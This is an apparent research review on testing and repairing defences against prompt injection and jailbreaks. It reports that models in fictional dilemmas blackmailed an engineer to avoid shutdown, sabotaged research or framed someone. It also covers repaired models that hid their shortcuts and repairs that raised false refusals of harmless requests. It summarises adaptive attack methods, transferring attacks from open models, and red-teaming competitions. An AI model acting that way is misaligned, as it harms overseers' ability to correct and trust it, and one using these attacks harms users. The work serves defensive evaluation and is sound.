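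Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, such as CaMeL, because attacks on them would be certain to fail in most of the scenarios. The study therefore gives strong evidence against defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack, but little evidence about structural defences.

### Human testers and automated search

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search program in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one human tester succeeded in each of the 29.

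The comparison is uneven, because up to about 500 people attacked each scenario, each with their own ideas, while the program had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The researchers think several independent runs would improve the program's score considerably, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

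Much of the group's advantage may therefore come from the number and variety of its testers. A developer could get some of the same benefit by running several different programs, but the 29 scenarios do not show how many it would need to match the group.

Even the success rates within the competition are hard to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against the undefended agent and 23.8% against the same agent protected by PromptGuard. This does not necessarily mean that the filter weakened the agent, because the success rate per submission depends on what participants chose to submit as well as on the defence. Participants decided how often to attack each version, and they earned more points for shorter attacks, so someone who had found a working attack had reason to keep submitting variations.

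### New attacks and adapted attacks

Unlike an old attack, an adaptive attack is usually both new and adjusted to the defence. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, come closest to separating these two differences. They tested web agents with pop-up windows designed to get them to enter login details, grant permissions or download a file.

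Zhang and colleagues used three sets of attacks. The older set contained openly malicious requests. The new fixed set hid its purpose in what looked like ordinary website notices. For the third set, a language model revised the new attacks for up to ten rounds, using a description of the defence and the defence's responses. Each chosen attack was then tested in three fresh runs, so that one lucky success during the search did not count. The table shows how often the attacks achieved their aim against a browser agent.

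| Defence | Older fixed set | New fixed set | Adapted attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | not tested |
| WARD, smaller version | 0% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| WARD, larger version | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

For both versions of WARD, which classifies web pages as malicious or harmless, nearly all of the increase came from the new fixed set. A developer using a newer fixed test would have found the weakness without adaptive attacks. For SnapGuard, which examines screenshots, adaptation added 65 percentage points. Almost all of SnapGuard's alarms on the new fixed set came from a check of the page's visual complexity, so its good score had little to do with recognising malicious requests.

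The sets also differed in difficulty. The undefended agent tried to follow 98.8% of the older attacks but completed only 35.1%, often because it could not finish a task with several steps. This explains only part of the difference between the first two columns, because the four defences also cut attempts on the older set to zero.

DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's request, gained the least from a static test and lost the least under adaptive attacks. It also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, so some of its resistance came from blocking ordinary browsing.

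Zhang and colleagues took the adapted attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on browser agents running two other models behind the same defences. Averaged across the defences, the attacks succeeded 84.1% of the time on one agent and 94.7% on the other. An attacker could therefore develop attacks on a freely available model, without access to the agent they want to hijack, and that agent's developer would have no failed attempts to notice.

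### Smaller gaps and weaker attackers

The difference between fixed and adaptive tests is not always so large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on two small models. For each defence, it compared the highest success rate among five fixed attacks with the highest among six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, these highest rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive average was only 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed one.

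The averages conceal large differences between the defences on Qwen3-4B:

| Defence | Highest static rate | Highest adaptive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| DataSentinel (secret test) | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign (trained on attacks) | 4.5% | 25.0% |

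PIGuard did far better than Prompt Sandwiching against static attacks but worse against adaptive ones. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two training methods on the model GPT-OSS-20B. Adaptive attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against the method that did better in static tests, compared with 37.0% against the other. Static tests can therefore lead developers to choose the wrong defence, which is worse than overstating how good the right one is.

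However, He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks are expensive. They chose those 40 largely because the undefended model had already failed on them, so the fixed attacks would probably have scored higher on them too. The highest success rate against the undefended model also rose by 11 points, which suggests that much of the average rise did not come from getting past the defences.

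Success rates also depended on the type of adaptive attack. Against the undefended Qwen model, the six adaptive attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time on average, slightly less than the 33.3% for the five fixed attacks, even though the adaptive attacks were tested on more vulnerable cases. Most of the highest adaptive rates came from one method, an evolutionary search that could make up to 200 queries per case.

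An adaptive attack can also fail for technical reasons. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to test a defence with PISmith, one of the six attackers that He and colleagues used. PISmith learns from its successes, but against most combinations of model and defence none of its attacks succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers limited their claims to static attacks and wrote that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence for a defence unless the same attacker succeeds against a comparable system without the defence.

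An attacker with little information can still do better than a fixed list of attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker a small budget and told it only whether its attacks had worked, not which defence it faced. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every static attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. The adaptive attacker got past four of the five defences that had kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero on that model. The exception was Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use.

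Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked much more often when the user left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do whatever a message required. A restriction such as Progent's needs a clear statement of what the user wants, which these requests do not provide.

### Long campaigns and output filters

An experiment can also give the same adaptive attacker more time, instead of comparing an old list of attacks with a new attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) did this with a chatbot whose hidden instructions contained three invented secrets, such as a password-like token. A language model sent ten attacks per round, kept the most successful and revised them for the next round. The researchers ran over 20,000 attacks against nine configurations: no defence, six single defences, all six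 together, and all except the output filter.

The output filter is ordinary program code outside the model. It compares each answer with the hidden instructions and blocks any answer that repeats part of them. In three runs of 500 rounds each, neither the filter alone nor the combination of all six defences allowed any leaks. Each setup therefore faced 15,000 attacks, if every run had its full 5,000.

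Deep and colleagues give the total for all six runs as 15,000, so one of their figures must be wrong, but both are large.

After 25 rounds, none of the other single defences had leaked all three secrets. When the attacker continued, each defence's leak score eventually reached at least 0.9 out of 1, the score for leaking all three. This took 39 rounds for a filter on the user's messages and 277 for a prompt with security rules at both ends. In most cases the score stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a tester watching the trend would have had little warning.

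Deep and colleagues conclude that only output filtering held, which is true by their strictest measure. But the combination of defences without the output filter leaked in only 23 of 5,000 attacks, and the worst score was 0.1. One complete secret would have scored 0.3, so the attacker had obtained only fragments of the instructions or the chatbot's name.

The output filter's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both the filter and the scoring program search for exact matches with the hidden text. If the chatbot had revealed a secret in reworded or encoded form, the filter would have missed it and the scoring program would not have counted it as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they do not report how many legitimate answers the filter blocked. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. Their safest recommendation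 is to keep secrets out of the prompt, since a model cannot reveal something it has never received.

### Skill, effort, access and timing

These experiments are strong evidence that static attack sets overstate robustness. The result recurs across research groups, models and kinds of defence, and the weaknesses in one comparison are mostly absent from another. For example, CAISI scored its attacks on held-out tasks, and Zhang and colleagues repeated theirs in fresh runs. How much static sets overstate robustness is much less certain, because it depends on the attacker's budget and the age of the set.

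The case for continuous testing is weaker. In each comparison, the attackers worked on one frozen version of the defence. The researchers gave them more skill, attempts or information than a fixed list of attacks allows, but did not test whether spreading the same work over a longer period would have uncovered more faults. Even the 277 rounds that Deep and colleagues needed amount to 2,770 automated attacks, which an auditor could run in one engagement. A good adaptive audit with a fixed end date might have found most of the faults described here.

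In the CAISI study, the upgraded Claude model resisted the attacks that had worked on its predecessor but was vulnerable to new ones. A developer who reused only the old attacks would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved. Developers therefore need new attacks for each new model, but these could come from either a permanent team or a separate audit before every release.

The attackers also did not necessarily discover new kinds of failure. Nasr and colleagues reviewed the attacks their search program had produced and noticed no completely new strategy. Most were new versions of methods already described. A team looking for failures nobody has imagined therefore cannot assume that an adaptive attacker will find them, especially if the team has told the attacker which harm to cause.

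## Experiments on whether fixing known failures stops new ones

Developers who train a model on attacks that worked need to know whether it also resists attacks it wasn't trained on. Microsoft's 75% reduction for Phi-3 does not show this. Researchers can test it by training copies of one model on different material and giving every copy the same unfamiliar test.

### Early experiments with people as attackers

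*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) describes a break-fix cycle on a filter for offensive messages. The researchers began with a classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers recruited online then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 such messages, added them to the training data, trained a new classifier and asked workers to beat that one. They did this three times.

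Workers could score up to five points, with two tries for each point. They averaged 4.56 against the original classifier, 2.56 after one repair and 1.6 after two. They had to write new messages each time, so the lower scores show that the repairs made new attacks harder to find. From the second round on, a message also had to get past the original classifier, but this made little difference because fewer than 1% of messages fooled the latest classifier without also fooling the original.

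The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. A classifier trained on these caught eight of 100 test messages from the third round of attacks. One trained on just the 1,000 attacks from the first round caught 22. Training on attacks therefore helped a classifier catch later attacks more than training on ordinary offensive messages did, although the classifier still missed most of them.

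Dinan and colleagues then asked workers to add an offensive reply to a conversation, while the classifier still judged each message alone. A cheerful "yes" is harmless by itself but cruel as an answer to some questions. The average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89. The paper also reports that 76.8% of messages got through in this setting, which is inconsistent with that score because it would imply about 4.7 with two tries per point. Both figures show that attacks had become easier again. Three rounds of repairs had not prepared the classifier for attacks that depended on information it did not receive.

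Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues asked whether training on difficult cases also helps with ordinary ones from other sources (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, 2021). They randomly assigned workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either with a bonus for each question that a model got wrong or with no model involved. Everyone worked from the same passages, and the researchers matched the number of questions per passage. The study involved 741 question writers and cost about $50,000.

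Models trained on the trick questions usually did better on other collections of trick questions. On one collection, the model RoBERTa gave the exact answer 21.9% of the time after training on trick questions and 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. But on most of 12 outside datasets, training on ordinary questions gave better results. BERT, an older model, did significantly better on nine of the 12 after ordinary training. On a set of biomedical questions, it gave the exact answer 35.1% of the time after ordinary training, compared with 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it.

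The bonus probably explains much of this. Workers trying to fool BERT wrote fewer questions about dates and people, which it seemed to handle well, and more that required numerical reasoning, so the training data overrepresented the model's weaknesses. Models also usually did better after training on a random sample of all the questions these workers wrote than on only the questions that fooled BERT. Developers who keep only the attacks that worked may be discarding useful training material.

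### Twenty rounds against a changing model

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of questions. Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that the benefits would take longer to appear, so they ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). Their models had to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. For instance, a model had to work out from a passage about the physicist Michael Faraday's family whether he had at least nine uncles and aunts.

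The researchers ran three versions of the experiment in parallel. One group of workers wrote sentences without a model, one tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 passed later checks. The researchers then trained the same starting model on each collection and tested it on nearly 1,000 examples that experts had written without trying to fool any model.

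For the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences gave the best results. By the twentieth round, the model trained on sentences aimed at a changing model was right 84.4% of the time and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. The model trained on sentences aimed at an unchanging model scored between the two. People averaged 93.2%.

This experiment comes close to the fair test missing from developers' reports. Two groups tried to fool a model for the same number of rounds, but only one group faced repaired versions. Training on that group's data gave better results, and the difference was statistically significant. When the researchers trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the same datasets, the advantage over data collected against the unchanged model was only 1.2 percentage points. The test measured accuracy on experts' questions, so it does not show how well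 either model would have resisted a new attacker.

The benefit was also limited to the ten paragraphs used for both the training sentences and the experts' test. On two test sets with other texts, all three trained models did about as well as the model they had started from. Adversarial examples also cost about twice as much each, because workers took longer to write and check them.

There is some theoretical reason to expect the first few rounds to help. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) analyses an idealised cycle in which each training run may fall short of the best possible model by a small error $\epsilon$. A static benchmark then leaves an overall error of order $\epsilon$, while three rounds of model building can reduce it to order $\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, if $\epsilon$ is 5%, the error falls from 5% to about 0.25%. For longer cycles, a related result shows that a model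 picked at random from the sequence will probably be accurate, but does not guarantee that the latest model will be.

### A larger haul of attacks and a weaker repair

Automated attackers can produce far more training examples than people can. He, Wang and colleagues (*PIPETTE*, November 2026) tested whether the attacker that succeeds most often is the best source of these examples. They used two programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both train a language model through reinforcement learning to write indirect prompt injections.

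The researchers ran each program for 250 training steps on 560 simulated tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark. Against an agent running on the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it when it completed the user's task without carrying out the planted one. They tested the copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attack methods that were not used in training. One was a fixed set of attacks called ChatInject, and the other two were adaptive searches that could make about 250 attempts per task. The researchers counted the tasks on which the most successful of the three methods hijacked the agent. The count was 19 of 40 for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 11 of 40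 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the model imitates the actions it took when there was no planted text. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked out of 40. The last column shows results for a third attacker, PIPETTE-Red, which they designed as a remedy.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
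|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks gave the worse result in three of the four settings, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. On Llama, the two programs had also collected similar numbers of attacks, so there was less reason to expect a difference. Even the gap of eight tasks is inconclusive, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten if the two copies were equally robust and their results independent. The study is better evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily help than that it does harm.

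The researchers picked ten tasks from each of AgentDojo's four environments, choosing only tasks on which fixed attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates do not describe AgentDojo as a whole. The test was also partly familiar to the models, because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo and the two share email and banking tools and some similar malicious goals.

### Counting strategies instead of attacks

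He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had found a few tricks and applied them to many tasks. Rewarding an attacker for each success does not push it to find a second trick while the first still works. PISmith encourages varied word choice, and RL-Hammer can also reward differences between whole attacks. But RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their program could earn this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

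To measure variety in the tricks themselves, He and colleagues needed to ignore the wording. A language model first reads each successful attack and explains in general terms how it redirects the agent, for example by pretending that the user's task is already finished. The explanation leaves out details such as names and account numbers. A second model turns it into a list of numbers, $x$, so that similar explanations get similar lists. An algorithm then looks for 32 basic strategies, $d_1$ to $d_{32}$, that can be combined to reproduce all the explanations:

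$$x \approx \gamma_1 d_1 + \gamma_2 d_2 + \dots + \gamma_{32} d_{32}.$$

The algorithm penalizes large weights $\gamma$, which pushes most of them to zero, so each explanation is a mixture of only a few strategies.

For each new attack, the method finds the known strategies that best reproduce the attack's explanation. Another language model grades how fully these strategies account for the attack, and the researchers convert the grade to a score $S$ between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the attack contains nothing new, even if its wording is unfamiliar.

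The researchers rebuilt the list of strategies after every 25 training steps and scored how well it accounted for the ChatInject attacks, which neither program had seen. If a program kept discovering useful strategies, the score should have kept rising. With RL-Hammer, it levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. With PISmith, it stayed flat or drifted down after the first two measurements, although the program kept collecting successful attacks.

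This supports the explanation but does not establish it. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and the result depends on how attacks are sorted into kinds, as it does with Good–Turing estimates. He and colleagues do not claim that a lack of variety is the only reason for the weak repairs.

### Rewarding attacks that use a new strategy

PIPETTE-Red earns an additional reward for novelty,

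$$r = \begin{cases} 1-S & \text{if the attack works,} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

The researchers update the list of strategies every 25 steps and keep the old ones on it, so a strategy stops earning this reward once it is listed. Failed attacks earn nothing, which prevents the program from collecting the reward with meaningless text.

PIPETTE-Red succeeded on 70.54% of the training tasks against Qwen, slightly more than PISmith. Its strategies also accounted for the ChatInject attacks much better than PISmith's did, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. Models trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks did best in all four settings, so its high success rate did not prevent a good repair.

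However, the programs differed in more than novelty. PIPETTE-Red worked on 12 tasks in each step while the other two worked on four, so it covered three times as many over the whole run. Some of the variety may have come from the extra tasks. A cleaner test would run PIPETTE-Red with the same settings but without the novelty reward.

He and colleagues also changed how the agent learns. Before acting, it must write out whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's task. It also receives feedback on individual words (strictly, on tokens, which can be parts of words). The researchers compare how likely the model would be to write each word after a note telling it to ignore the planted text and after a note telling it to obey:

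$$r_{\text{word}} = \log\frac{p(\text{word} \mid \text{ignore})}{p(\text{word} \mid \text{obey})}.$$

Training makes words with a positive value more likely. This feedback indicates where a run went wrong, whereas an ordinary reward indicates only that the whole run failed.

The researchers tested the complete method with the stronger of the two adaptive searches, on the same 40 tasks:

| Model | Tasks hijacked without the method | With a rival form of training | With PIPETTE |
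|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 | not tested | 4 |

The attacking model in this search had only four billion parameters, and He and colleagues expect that a search with a larger budget might succeed more often. They ran only one round, attacking the original model, training it and testing the result. They acknowledge that this cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only in the repaired model. PIPETTE gives developers a reason to seek more varied attacks, but it does not test whether further rounds would help.

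### An attacker and a defender that learn together

AdvGame, a method that researchers at Meta released in December 2025, removes the separation between rounds by training an attacking model and a defending model at the same time (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*). The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewords it without changing its meaning. It does well if the defender helps with the harmful request or declines the harmless one. The defender's goals are the opposite, so it cannot do well by refusing everything. The researchers avoided a simpler rule that counts any bad answer as a win for the attacker, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish.

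They tested the defenders with three adaptive jailbreak methods. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack method | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |

PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, as AdvGame's own attacker does. GCG produces unreadable text, which AdvGame's training deliberately excluded. The training also reduced GCG's success rate, but about a quarter of its attacks still succeeded. Protection against unfamiliar attacks also varied between models. On DAN, a fixed set of jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 36.3% to 10.3% for Qwen but only from 49.3% to 42.0% for Llama.

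Paulus and colleagues also trained a Qwen defender against an attacker that learned to produce its output in the right format but never learned to attack better. On three fixed sets of attacks, that defender failed 5.1%, 16.6% and 15.0% of the time, compared with 4.7%, 8.5% and 10.3% for the defender trained against an attacker that did improve. Training against the improving attacker helped on two of the three tests and made almost no difference on the other, which broadly agrees with OpenAI's smaller experiment with GPT-Red.

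Averaging the models mattered more. The researchers normally generate training examples from a running average of recent versions of each model, which keeps training stable. Without this averaging, the three failure rates rose to 19.9%, 49.5% and 25.0%, even though the attacker was still learning. Experiments that compare repeated attacks with a single batch therefore need to keep such details the same, because differences in them may hide the effect of repetition.

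### Training on the test case and training more broadly

Models can also fail without an attacker. In 2025 Anthropic found that models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the company's attempts to fix this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They measured how often a model misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, where it had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average rate across the three was 22%.

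They first tried the obvious fix, which was to generate thousands of similar scenarios, keep about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and train on those. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers using extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1%.

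Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not improve the audit results, even though it appeared to almost solve the problem on the test itself. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained it on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

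Training that resembled the test less generalised better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The model is not under threat and has no tools to misuse. With three million tokens of these conversations, it did as well on the original test as with about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and it had the best overall score for misbehaviour in the audit.

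In a late step, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. When the researchers left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the broader subject matter alone was barely better than no repair. The comparison with the test-like scenarios therefore reflects differences in both the subject of the conversations and the care taken with the answers.

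In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first trained on different documents about intended behaviour. How far a repair generalises thus depends partly on what the model learned earlier.

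These experiments concern a model's general conduct, so they do not show that training on ethical advice would help an agent recognise a planted email. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak, but it is hard to know in advance whether a failure is narrow.

### Side effects of repairs

A repaired model may have learned to recognise only the wording of its training examples. Wallace and colleagues looked for wording clues in their data by having a model judge each sentence without seeing the paragraph. It was right on 75.4% of the ordinary sentences and 69.7% of those written to fool the changing model. Always choosing the more common answer would have been right less than 60% of the time, so even the second set contained clues in its wording. A developer can check whether a repair relies on such clues by testing the model on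 known attack strategies in new wording and on new strategies.

Repairs can also make a model less useful. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before training, but only 15% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 16% after the same training on PISmith's. These copies had seemed fairly robust, with six and eight hijacked tasks out of 40, but those low counts may reflect a reduced ability to carry out any task, including an attacker's. After PIPETTE's full training, the model completed 41% of the ordinary tasks. On Qwen3.6-27B, however, the full training lowered the share of user tasks completed during one of the adaptive attacks from 97.5% to 87.5%.

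Repairs can also cause false refusals or, in a filter, false alarms. Dinan and colleagues tested their classifier on ordinary Wikipedia comments after three rounds of repairs. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that were offensive, fell from 85% to 71%. For every 1,000 offensive comments, the repaired classifier caught about 45 more than the original but wrongly flagged about 205 more harmless ones. A classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages had a precision of 82%, so training on the attacks caused most of the decline.

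AdvGame rewards the defender for answering harmless requests, but this did not fully prevent false refusals. The share of harmless prompts that Llama answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on one set, but rose from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest, the public set that Microsoft used for Phi-3. A developer who ran only XSTest would have concluded that the repair reduced false refusals.

Some repairs introduce new faults. The 100 test messages from the third round of attacks by Dinan and colleagues had all fooled the second-round classifier, but the first-round classifier caught 22 of them. The second repair had made the filter harder to fool overall but had opened gaps that the previous version did not have. Kaushik and colleagues saw a similar loss when they added trick questions to BERT's original training data. On a dataset of search questions, the share of exact answers fell from 11.3% to 8.7%, whereas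 adding ordinary questions raised it to 13.6%.

The most troublesome side effect of a repair is that it can remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which an accidental penalty on the model's written reasoning made it mention its shortcuts less often, which did not mean that it took fewer. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They now prefer to train on material that looks unlike the test, so that a better score is more likely to reflect a change in the model's wider behaviour.

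## Public competitions, bounties and repeated expert testing

Developers who repair a model usually also choose the attacks they test it with, so the repair and the test can miss the same flaws. Outside attackers bring other ideas, and developers recruit them in several ways. Some enter their models in public competitions with cash prizes. Others offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report, or let experts from a government institute attack a safeguard before release.

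Good attackers can have unlikely backgrounds. The top performer on the original version of Arena, a competition website run by the security company Gray Swan, was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A large group also tries more approaches than a single program would, which may be why people beat the automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

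But competitions make it hard to tell how much effort a model has withstood, because people decide whether to enter, which models to attack and when to give up. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A lower success rate could therefore mean that models have improved or that skilled attackers have left.

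### The 2025 agent competition

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people on Arena made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules. As Zou, Lin and colleagues report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the competition covered 22 models and 44 simulated scenarios. In one, an agent sold insulin with a legal price limit of $35 a vial, and participants had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks as well as speed and first successes, so participants had a reason to repeat attacks that worked.

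Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.4% of the total, and participants got every model to show every kind of forbidden behaviour that the organisers had set as a target. Zou and colleagues give a success rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, which can presumably contain several attempts each. By that measure, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks in the chat 5.7%.

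The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. One attack per target produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks per target produced nearly all of them in most models. The attacks also worked on two models that were not in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, so someone with access to the collection could have hijacked a new model without devising new attacks.

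### The indirect prompt injection competition

Gray Swan later held a three-week competition on indirect prompt injection alone, with help from AI companies and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. An attack usually counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

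| | 2025 agent competition | Indirect prompt injection competition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Agents may have improved despite the similar success rates, because the competitions differed. The second had newer models and required attackers to hide what they had done. But it also gave attackers unusual advantages: they could read the whole conversation in advance, they knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off any filters around their models. The rates therefore describe models under conditions that favoured attackers, and a finished product might resist attacks better.

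Participants hijacked all 13 models, but some far more often than others. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios for Claude and in all 37 for Gemini. A model's score on a difficult science test did not reliably predict its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

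The 50 busiest participants made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate, so uneven attention probably does not explain a 17-fold difference between models. Still, each model's rate depends heavily on what a few dozen people chose to try.

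For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Böhme and Falk measured diminishing returns in software, but they counted each vulnerability once. The competition's organisers removed only exact copies, so a slightly reworded attack counted as a new success, and the two results do not necessarily conflict. The steady rise shows that participants could keep exploiting the models, but not that they kept finding new kinds of fault.

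One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers found five such groups of widely effective attacks, and four of them each came from a single person. This is good evidence for inviting many testers, because a smaller competition could easily have missed one of those four people and the weakness they exposed.

To see how attacks transfer, the researchers reran 2,679 successful ones on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the 276 that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this one-way pattern. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks that worked on weaker ones will therefore overestimate its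 resistance.

Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, was vulnerable to 16% of the collected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That suggests progress between versions, but nobody in the competition had tried to adapt an attack to the newer model.

Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. This would keep the attacks current but make trends hard to interpret, because the scenarios, models and participants would all change at once. Keeping one older model and a few secret scenarios in every round would help show whether results changed because the models were better or the attackers were weaker.

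### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Competitions compare many models at once, whereas Anthropic has used bounties to test successive versions of one safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters check what users send to a model and what the model answers. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden content, separate from the document about Claude's values. A language model writes training examples from the list, so Anthropic can extend the filters to a new danger by changing the list.

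The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most of the forbidden questions in a field. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people through the bounty platform HackerOne to look for one. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. About 183 took an active part, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. The researchers estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, but the plausible range is about 3,200 to 7,400 because the estimate relies partly on the testers' own accounts.

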